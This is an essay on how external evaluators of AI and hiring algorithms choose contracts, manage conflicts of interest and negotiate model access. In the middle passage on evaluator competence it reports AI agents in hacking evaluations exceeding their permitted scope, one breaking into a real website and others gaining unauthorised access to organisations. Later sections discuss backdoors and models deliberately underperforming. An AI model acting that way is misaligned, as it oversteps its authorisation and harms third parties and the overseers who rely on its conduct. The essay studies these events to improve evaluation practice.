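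Neither audit established whether high-scoring candidates went on to do their jobs well. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. ORCAA excluded the assessments that HireVue customises for particular employers, and took HireVue's word on whether it had made the changes they discussed. The Markup reports that ORCAA did not examine the code or training data, though HireVue said it had not restricted access. The Northeastern team read the source code, but excluded customised models and pymetrics' annual checks on models already in use. It assumed that the material pymetrics supplied was representative, and watched a live demonstration as a partial check on this.

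Northeastern's contract allowed the team to publish its results even if they reflected badly on pymetrics, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. The team kept the final say over its text and put the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement online. Wilson says in *Algorithm Audits* that he had to sign the non-compete to get access. At the company's request, the team removed a section on how pymetrics trains its models from the public version of Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and marked the removal. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the later academic paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

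ORCAA's report does not describe its publication terms, so a reader cannot tell from it whether ORCAA could have published a damning one. HireVue released the report, and *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers to HireVue for a copy. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

HireVue's press release quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited case "representative" (HireVue (2021)), although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused the company of mischaracterising the audit, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue replied that it had published the report and specified which case the audit covered. Both points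 are true, and critics could find the discrepancy because the report was public. But the word "representative" invited readers to extend the finding to products that ORCAA had not examined.

The Northeastern team wrote that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to stated limits. Axios's *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* paraphrases Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, as saying the audit was meant to ensure that the company's tests did not produce a disparate impact on race or gender. The team had checked how pymetrics screened models before use and had not measured outcomes for real applicants. Polli's description overstates the audit less than HireVue's did, and some of the overstatement may come from Axios's wording.

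Northeastern had much better terms, but ORCAA's looser method still produced useful findings. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little material. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap in referrals to human scorers, although ORCAA does not report whether the candidates did any better as a result. ORCAA described the process as "an extended conversation" that ended in lists of tasks for HireVue. Much of this was useful consulting, but HireVue caused a problem by presenting it to customers as assurance. If ORCAA had asked for the press release sentence at the start, it could have objected to the word "representative" before taking the job.

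### When the system itself is the objection

An evaluator may not want to help a client even if the client has a clear purpose, offers good terms and would act on bad news. Suppose a police force wants a face recognition system tested for bias before using it at political demonstrations. If the evaluator finds that the system often misidentifies darker-skinned people and the vendor fixes this, the police will stop fewer people by mistake, but they will also get better at tracking protesters. Tests of military targeting software raise the same problem, because a more accurate system may spare bystanders but also make its owner more willing to use it.

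The case for refusing is that a technical test can lend respectability to a system whose critics object to it on other grounds. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that an audit of hiring software should examine the assumptions and intentions behind it as well as whether it works as intended. If a client excludes those intentions from the audit, a favourable report may settle a public argument about them even though the evaluator was not allowed to examine them.

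One argument for accepting the work is that the client may well deploy the system anyway. An evaluator may be the only outsider who sees how often it fails, and some of those failures would put innocent people in prison or kill them. An evaluator that refuses all military work also gives up any chance to tell a defence ministry that a system is not ready.

Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends on what the evaluator expects a good result to lead to. An evaluator can ask itself whether it would be content to see the system pass. Testing makes sense if it objects only to an unreliable version of the system. If it would object even to a version that worked perfectly, it should refuse, because it would be helping something it thinks wrong and because a client could fairly doubt its impartiality.

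An evaluator who refuses a contract can sometimes still scrutinize the system. The Markup describes how Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini exposed racial and gender bias in Amazon's Rekognition, a face recognition product, without the company's involvement. They could do this because outsiders could test the product, so the same approach won't work for a classified weapon or an unreleased model.

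Testing can also help create a dangerous capability. A large set of difficult hacking tasks with automatic scoring measures how well a model can hack, but a developer can also train the model on it. The evaluator can keep the tasks on its own computers, bar the client from training on them, and report scores without solutions. These precautions make sense when the client needs the measurement to decide on safeguards. If the client mainly wants the tasks, or asks the evaluator to keep improving the model's performance after the safety question is answered, the work is development and the evaluator should refuse it.

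### Whether the evaluator is fit for the work

An evaluator should check its own fitness just as thoroughly. Under the IAASB's standard, a team can rely on outside experts as long as it can still take responsibility for the conclusion. Both hiring audits handled gaps in expertise honestly. ORCAA said it had accepted HireVue's assurances on data security because cybersecurity was not its field. The Northeastern team, who were computer scientists, declined to judge whether pymetrics' games measured anything relevant to a job. HireVue commissioned a separate audit from industrial psychology specialists (HireVue (2021)). But excluding a subject works only if the conclusion does not depend on it. A team with no biologist, for example, should not accept a contract to decide whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

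An evaluator running routine automated tests can compare its methods with *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote partly for third-party evaluators. More dangerous tests also require the skill to contain the system being tested, and several such tests went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) described two cases. The UK's AI Security Institute had given AI agents live internet access for a hacking exercise without telling them clearly how they could use it, and later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise. At Irregular, a security testing company, a misconfigured environment gave models unintended internet access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Anthropic's *Investigating three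 real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations through a third-party test environment.

These were experienced evaluators, so a good reputation is not enough evidence that an evaluator is competent to run a new kind of test. Before accepting a hacking evaluation, the evaluator should know which outside systems the model could reach, who will be watching, and how quickly they could stop it. The AI Security Institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but didn't detect it until three days after the evaluation began.

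An evaluator also needs enough staff time. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity with skill at drawing out a model's full abilities. An evaluator may have only one such person, and another client may already have booked them for the same week. The evaluator should therefore name the people who will do the work and check that they have enough free days to do it, write the report and argue over it with the client. If the specialist is available only to sign the result, the evaluator should turn the job down or drop the part that needs the specialist.

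The evaluator must also be able to protect what the client gives it. An unreleased model with its safeguards removed is valuable to criminals, and an evaluator is usually much smaller than the developer whose model it holds. METR (2026) gives a candid account of two security incidents that shows how security can fail at such an organisation.

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker got the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because it was accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, its dashboard omitted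 some requests, and the key had no spending limit.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and attempted to deceive staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the faulty service down after the warning, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually reported the bug.

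METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. In the first, its precautions worked. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential material, so the stolen key didn't expose any. The second is more worrying for evaluators in general, because METR had a sound system for separating sensitive data and a recognised security certification, and neither prevented a dataset from being misplaced. METR has since isolated its public services from its internal ones, hired a security lead and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

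An evaluator with weaker defences than METR's can often avoid holding the material. The Northeastern team did all its analysis on a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied, which met the company's concerns about leaks. But a client running the machine may be able to watch the tests, so the evaluator needs an agreement about what the client can log. If the evaluator can neither protect the material nor work safely on the client's systems, it should decline access to the material and claim only what it can learn without it.

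| What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|
| The client cannot name a decision that the result would inform | Ask to speak to whoever decides; refuse if no decision emerges and the work has no research value |
| The planned tests cannot support the sentence the client hopes to publish | Change the tests or the sentence; refuse if the client will change neither |
| No result would alter what the client does | Refuse, unless the evaluator can publish and others could act on the findings |
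| The client needs to meet a legal duty | Accept; name the legal test in the conclusion and bar wider claims |
| The main audience is the client's own engineers | Accept as consulting; bar the client from citing it as independent evidence of safety |
| The last evaluator lost the work after criticising the client | Speak to it and examine its findings; refuse if the client rules them out of scope |
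| The evaluator would object to the deployment even if the system worked perfectly | Refuse; consider testing the product without the client if outsiders can reach it |
| The client could use the tests to build a dangerous capability | Keep the tasks private and bar training on them; refuse if the client mainly wants the tasks |
| The evaluator lacks expertise or free staff for part of the work | Bring in a specialist, move the date or exclude that part; refuse if the conclusion depends on it |
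| The evaluator cannot contain the model during a test | Postpone the test until it can; otherwise refuse |
| The evaluator cannot protect unreleased models or confidential data | Work on the client's systems or take less access and claim less; otherwise refuse |

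## Payment, staff ties and other conflicts of interest

An evaluator can have the right skills and good security and still be wrong for a job because it needs the client's money, or because its staff own shares in the company or have friends or job prospects there. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could bias the evaluator or give others reason to suspect bias. Appearances matter because readers can see who paid for the work and who did it, but not how the evaluator reached its judgement.

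The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes a test from METR's policy. Staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The SEC similarly judges auditors by what a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude.

Evaluators can't avoid ties to AI companies altogether. Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at the companies that build them, and those companies can supply computing power that a small nonprofit would struggle to afford. The remedy depends largely on whether the tie belongs to one person or to the organisation. If one researcher used to work for the client, a colleague can take their place, but this doesn't help when the whole organisation depends on the client's fees,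 because every colleague has the same conflict.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it leaves to disclosure

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the standard in December 2025. The forum says Transluce and METR were among the first to adopt it.

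AEF-1's independence rules treat control differently from every other tie. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the two main conditions. One, in section 2.2, is that the company providing the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For example, an evaluator that OpenAI owned could not test OpenAI's models and claim to meet the standard.

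Section 2.4 only requires the evaluator to clearly disclose ties that fall short of control. For example, the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding and say whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the client or a direct competitor. Answering "yes" does not in itself disqualify the evaluator, so in principle someone on the client's payroll could help evaluate the client, as long as the evaluator disclosed this in the report.

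Disclosure helps people who read the whole report, but a customer who sees only the press release will not learn about the conflict. Disclosure may also change how the conflicted person behaves. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Results from a laboratory game may not carry over to risk reports, but they are a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

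The Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter than section 2.4. It says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter is not binding, but evaluators can put both conditions into their contracts.

### The stricter rules for financial auditors

Audit rules ban several ties outright. Many countries base theirs on the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), and the SEC has its own rules for companies listed in the United States. Both forbid audit fees that depend on the result and bar audit team members, their spouses and their dependants from owning shares in the client.

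People who move between auditor and client face waiting periods. Under the IESBA code, a lead partner on a listed company's audit cannot become its finance chief until the company has published accounts covering at least a full year that the partner did not help audit. The SEC also requires a gap of about a year. It also bars a client's former employees from auditing any period in which they worked there. Long relationships are a concern even without a job change, so the IESBA code makes a lead partner leave a listed client's audit after seven years and stay away for five.

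The IESBA code also requires audit firms to make staff report when they begin employment negotiations with a client. The firm can then take the person off the audit or have a colleague review the judgements they made. AI evaluators could easily adopt the same rule now.

The IESBA rule on fee dependence sets a threshold of 15 per cent of the audit firm's total fees for listed companies, banks and other clients of wide public interest. If fees from such a client exceed the threshold, the firm must tell the client's board. After two consecutive years above it, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the work before it issues its opinion. After five, it must resign unless there is a compelling public interest in its staying. For other clients, the threshold is 30 per cent over five consecutive years, and the remedy is an outside review.

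Suppose an evaluator applies the stricter rule to a developer whose business with it grows over six years.

| Year | Evaluator's income | Fees from the developer | Share | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0m | $0.48m | 12% | Nothing |
| 2 | $5.0m | $0.90m | 18% | Tell the developer's board |
| 3 | $5.0m | $1.10m | 22% | Consider an outside review before reporting |
| 4 | $5.5m | $1.10m | 20% | The same |
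| 5 | $6.0m | $1.20m | 20% | The same |
| 6 | $6.0m | $1.50m | 25% | The same, then stop working for the developer |

The 30 per cent rule would never have required the evaluator to act. The stricter rule is more appropriate for evaluating a frontier developer, because people who have never heard of the evaluator may rely on its report.

The evaluator could avoid losing the client by acting earlier, since its dependence gets harder to reduce as it grows. To bring the developer's share down to 15 per cent in year six, it would have to find another $4 million from other sources or cut the developer's fees to about $790,000. It should also count donated computing. If the developer had given it $500,000 in free model use in the first year, the developer's share of its total support would have been about 22 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

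Accountants designed these percentages for a market with thousands of clients, but only five AI developers signed the White House Accord. An evaluator funded only by equal fees from all five would get 20 per cent of its income from each. To keep each at 15 per cent, it would need to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere. The threshold is also a convention, and nobody has shown that bias begins there. A more direct check is whether the evaluator could pay its staff for a year if the client left.

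### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

All these rules are based on the assumption that auditors are more lenient with whoever pays them. The best field evidence for this comes from Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

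The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had several parts:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

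Auditors routinely filed false reports under the old system. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while the independent engineers found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about plants in the reformed one. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

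The researchers in the Gujarat experiment changed payment, selection and checking together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. An auditor who knows that an engineer may repeat the measurement has a good reason to be honest, whoever pays. AI evaluators who cite the experiment as an argument for pooled funding should therefore also ask for random assignment and repeat tests. Repeat tests are feasible for a fixed set of hacking tasks but much harder for an embedded evaluation, where a second team would need the same access and might interview different people.

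Gujarat's auditors also seem to have invented many of their readings, sometimes for very low fees. If a researcher softens a sentence about a model's intentions, the distortion is subtler, and a second measurement might not reveal it. The experiment is strong evidence that a market in which companies choose and pay their own inspectors can go badly wrong, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be among AI evaluators.

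### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's first essay, in November 2026, questioned whether the Forum's members were independent at all. People involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, a 19-page standard. On 3 December he replied with a list of loopholes in it, several illustrated with real cases. He also noted that the standard doesn't draw on the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields, and that the main organization of medical journal editors has a policy about a page long.

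AEF-1's checklist covers only current jobs, so it misses staff who left the client last month or hope to start there next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one person who worked on its November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own report, which disclosed them even though the checklist did not require this. His complaint is a good criticism of the standard but a weaker one of METR. Under the IESBA code, though, disclosure alone would not have been enough, and an audit firm would also have had to consider removing the person or reviewing their work.

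Bak-Coleman's second case involves Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR in 2025. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI in early 2026, credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure, but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. The SEC's rule on former employees might have allowed his involvement, because he had left OpenAI before the months METR assessed. But *PNAS* would have expected a disclosure, and one line in the report would have been enough.

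The third case is closer to an evaluator reviewing their own work. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that models could manipulate people's opinions, and is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, which describes OpenAI's safety testing of that model. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. The conflict is milder because the two subjects differ. If Transluce had been checking OpenAI's claims about persuasion, it should have given that part to someone else.

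Bak-Coleman illustrates family conflicts of interest with an invented example. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves to found an evaluator with a grant from their father's charity, and then evaluates her company while she offers him a lucrative job. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. Section 2.4's general duty to disclose potential conflicts probably would, but only if the brother recognised the problem and volunteered it. The SEC's rules would keep him off an audit of the company because his sister ran it, whether or not he disclosed the relationship.

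Friendships are harder to write rules for, and they are common in AI safety. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the independence standards that apply to accountants.

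That may go too far, because an audit firm can often solve the problem by changing the team. But auditors have gotten into trouble over close relationships. In 2016 EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges involving two partners. One had been in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other had become too friendly with a client's finance chief. An evaluator should at least ask its staff whether they live with, are dating or are close friends with anyone whose work they will judge.

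Section 2.2 does not mention control by the client's rivals. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, though Goodfire has already announced the investment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

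Investment from a client's rival could make an evaluator harsher, and might worry a client about to share its secrets. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a sensible compromise for their medical guideline panels. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator with a rival's money could do technical work while someone else wrote the conclusion. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the conflict is less serious than it would be in a public verdict on OpenAI's safety.

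**Donors.** Refusing a client's money does not help much if the client's investors fund the evaluator indirectly. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, with staff moving among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and notes that AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

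Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. Moving the shares removes the donor's personal profit, but a charity that holds them still has more to give away when the company does well. He says his argument is about the structure, whatever the individuals intend. That focus also limits the argument, since a diagram of who funded whom cannot show that a donor changed a finding.

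Donors might also bias evaluators toward alarming findings. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophes. A donor who fears a catastrophe may welcome an alarming report, while one with shares in Anthropic may not, and the same donor could have both motives. Rather than guess which motive is stronger, evaluators can name their large donors, ask them about their holdings in AI companies, publish the answers, and withhold all drafts from them.

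### Accenture as evaluator, supplier and customer

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture combines several of these ties. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Accenture is also a customer and, according to Stanciuc, has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an earlier deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. When Anthropic announced that deal, it said the two companies would jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design new products for Accenture's clients.

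A test of fee dependence would miss the problem. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion in fees, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. Accenture could lose the work without much financial harm, which in one respect makes it more independent than a small nonprofit. The share would be far larger for Faculty, the business within Accenture that leads the evaluation, and under the IESBA code, firms should consider how much a single office or partner relies on a client.

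The bigger conflict is that Accenture makes money by helping other companies use Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could damage Accenture's sales. Audit rules generally let a firm buy a client's products on ordinary terms, so Accenture's use of Claude in its own offices would be acceptable. But an audit firm could not have a significant arrangement with a client to design and sell products together.

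The partnership also seems to conflict with the Forum's condition about other significant business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published in October 2026, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet these criteria, because a company can share a large interest with Anthropic without depending on it.

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, but that would only change who pays for the evaluation, and Accenture would still be selling Claude. Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from the teams that sell Claude and not tying their pay to either business. Accenture has a lot to offer in testing safeguards and explaining how large companies use models. For a public verdict on whether Claude is safe, though, Anthropic should rely on evaluators that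 don't sell it.

### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Epoch AI's experience with OpenAI shows how secrecy can make an ordinary funding arrangement much worse. In November 2024 Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The best models at the time solved under 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

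At about the same time, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, explained on the forum LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either fact until around the launch of o3. Some contributors had not known that OpenAI was involved, and Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

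No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the difference from OpenAI's own result, including that OpenAI might have given its model more computing time and that the two tests used different sets of problems. These explanations are plausible, but readers who had learned late about the money and the access had more reason to doubt them, and because the promise was verbal, Epoch had little evidence to show them.

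Epoch later arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, which gave Epoch an independent check. It could have asked for that at the start, along with a written ban on training and permission to name its funder. An evaluator should refuse any contract that requires it to hide who is paying. Without that information, contributors cannot decide whether they want to help the client, and readers cannot judge the result.

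### Refusing, capping or pooling the money

METR refuses developers' money but accepts some help in kind. Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) for METR's November 2026 assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used most of them to analyse data. Free tokens for one assessment are a minor tie, a bit like a desk for a visiting auditor, but they become a more serious one if the evaluator's other research would stop without them.

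METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page, so it can afford to lose any one client. Few evaluators can raise that much, and a donor who wants to prevent catastrophes is unlikely to pay for a check on a hospital's referral software. Even when an evaluator refuses fees, the client still controls future access, which can influence the evaluator as strongly as money.

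Almost any evaluator can cap each client's share of its income, publish the cap and report the actual figures every year. It should agree a fixed price before starting and collect it whatever the report concludes, preferably before the client sees the findings. It should also avoid discussing further paid work until the report is out, because a promised contract can act as a bonus for a favourable report. A cap limits how much income an evaluator loses if one client leaves, but clients still choose their own evaluators and may all prefer lenient ones.

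A pooled fund could take the choice of evaluator away from AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is largely right about unreleased models but overstated in general, since governments test some models and anyone can test a public one.

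A funding pool doesn't remove the conflict of interest if developers can cut their contributions after a bad report, because evaluators will know they can. The conflict also remains if developers run the board that awards the work. American audit regulation offers a better model. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, gets most of its money from compulsory charges on listed companies and brokers, none of which can withhold payment because they dislike an inspection. However, compulsory charges require a law, and government funding would expose evaluators to political pressure instead.

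A compulsory pool that also assigns the evaluators is the most promising of these options for public verdicts on frontier models, because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Until such a pool exists, evaluators that have donors should refuse developers' fees for these verdicts. Capped fees are reasonable for narrower commissioned tests, where the client is paying for a measurement that someone else could repeat.

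### Ties that should end an engagement

An evaluator should refuse if the client owns or controls it, if its pay depends on what it finds, or if it must conceal the funding. Changing the staff can't fix these conflicts. It should also refuse if losing the client would put it out of business, or if it would be giving a public verdict on a product that it sells or helped to build. In the last case, it could still offer consulting, as long as the work is labeled as consulting.

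Most ties between individual staff and the client need less drastic treatment. Anyone with shares in the client should sell them or stay off the evaluation. Someone who has recently left the company can explain how its systems work but should not judge anything they built or approved there. Banning all former employees for several years would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the people best able to notice what the company has left out. Anyone who starts discussing a job with the client should come off the work at once, and a colleague should recheck the work they have already done. If no one else can do the work, the evaluator should postpone it or drop that part.

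Evaluators should ask staff about these ties before signing and again before publishing, since a client may offer someone a job during the engagement. In the report, they should describe each remaining tie beside the conclusion it might affect and say what they did about it. Readers learn much more from a statement such as "One member of the team began job talks with the client in the final week, and two colleagues repeated that person's analysis" than from a "No" on a checklist.

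## How much access and time a conclusion requires

An evaluator with no ties to the client can still endorse a claim it has no evidence for, because the contract allowed too little time or access. The best protection is to start with the claim the client hopes to publish, list the evidence that would support it, and compare that list with the time and access on offer. The evaluator can then use the gap to decide whether to accept the contract, narrow the conclusion or refuse.

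### Working back from the conclusion

Suppose a developer wants to publish the sentence "This model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent". An evaluator would need at least four things to support it:

- a version of the model without its safety training and filters, because a refusal can hide knowledge that someone else might extract;
- chemists who can tell a workable answer from a plausible one;
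- time to improve the prompts and repeat attempts that failed for trivial reasons;
- the developer's own test results, in case its staff succeeded where the evaluator failed.

If the contract offers one week with the public version, the evaluator can bring the chemists but lacks the other three. It could still report that its chemists spent a week with the public version and got no workable instructions, which might help the developer decide whether its filters are ready. The evaluator can sign if the developer agrees to publish that narrower sentence, but should refuse if the developer insists on "cannot".

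A single workable recipe for something dangerous would be enough to show that the model can help make it. An evaluator with limited access may therefore discover a danger that it could never have ruled out. This is a good reason to accept some restricted contracts, as long as the evaluator can report what it finds.

What an evaluator can conclude also depends on the test setup. OpenAI points out that an AI agent's performance depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, tracks its work and helps it recover from mistakes. A model that fails in an evaluator's basic harness may still succeed in the client's more sophisticated product. OpenAI considers reports most useful when they specify which claim the setup is meant to test.

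| Conclusion the client wants | Evidence it needs | What a week of prompting supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | One verified success | The same conclusion, if an attempt succeeds |
| The model cannot do it | A version without safeguards, further training, good tools, weeks of attempts | "We did not get it to do this with these methods" |
| The safeguards fail on fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary requests | About 300 independent, representative requests with no failures, and reliable scoring | The same conclusion, if the evaluator can run and check that many |
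| The safeguards stop determined attackers | Details of the filters, their response to each prompt, time to adapt the attacks | A list of the attacks that worked and failed |
| The model does not deceive its users | Its reasoning and internal signals, records of real use, a detector that works on unfamiliar lies | Examples of deception, if any turn up |
| The company would notice if its internal models misbehaved | Monitoring records, a list of everywhere the models run, interviews with staff | Nothing, so the evaluator should refuse |

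### Three levels of access

An evaluator can strengthen its request for access by citing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers that have signed it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. A developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

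The Code also requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, its chains of thought and its internal signals. Signatories must also provide relevant information about training and earlier test results, along with enough computing power and engineering support. They may not store or analyse test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable evaluation period for most risks and methods.

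These terms bind few clients. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations. A hospital that rents a model is not among them, but its evaluator can still use the terms as a starting point.

"Adequate" and "appropriate" are open to dispute. To make them more concrete, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels. Each level specifies how deeply the evaluator can examine the model, what information the developer provides, and how much time the evaluator has.

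At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has "black-box" access, meaning it sends prompts and reads the outputs, including the chain of thought. It also gets versions from earlier in training and a version without safety training, and it can switch off the input and output filters. The developer explains how its safeguards work, describes the training topics in general terms, and states whether its own tests produced conflicting results. This access is enough to find obvious weaknesses and roughly gauge what the model can do. It is poorly suited to finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, because nobody can try every possible prompt.

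AL2 adds "grey-box" access. The evaluator can fine-tune the model, or train it further on the evaluator's own data, which may bring out abilities that prompting missed. It can also see how the filters respond and how likely the model was to choose each word. With those probabilities, it can estimate how often a behaviour would occur from fewer samples, because it doesn't have to wait for the behaviour to appear. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail. The evaluator still cannot fully inspect the model's internals, so it may miss something that neither prompting nor fine-tuning brings out.

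AL3 is "white-box" access. The evaluator can read and alter the signals inside the model as it runs, fine-tune the model towards any objective, and see full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. This gives the evaluator the best chance of catching a model that hides an ability or deliberately underperforms. It also creates the greatest security risk, because someone with this access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3 access on a closed commercial model.

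They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They think developers could already provide AL2 easily. They based the levels on public information and accept that others may read the Code differently. In places they treat the 20 days as a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording.

All three levels assume at least 20 business days, so a five-day contract is below AL1 even if it offers everything else on the list. Actual contracts have often allowed far less time. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that broke. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version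 the evaluator never saw.

A client can make up for some restrictions by being more generous elsewhere. If it cannot delay a release, it can explain its safeguards on the first day so that the evaluator doesn't spend the week working them out. But a complete list of training data won't reveal a backdoor, and access to the model's internal signals is little use to a team with no time to study them.

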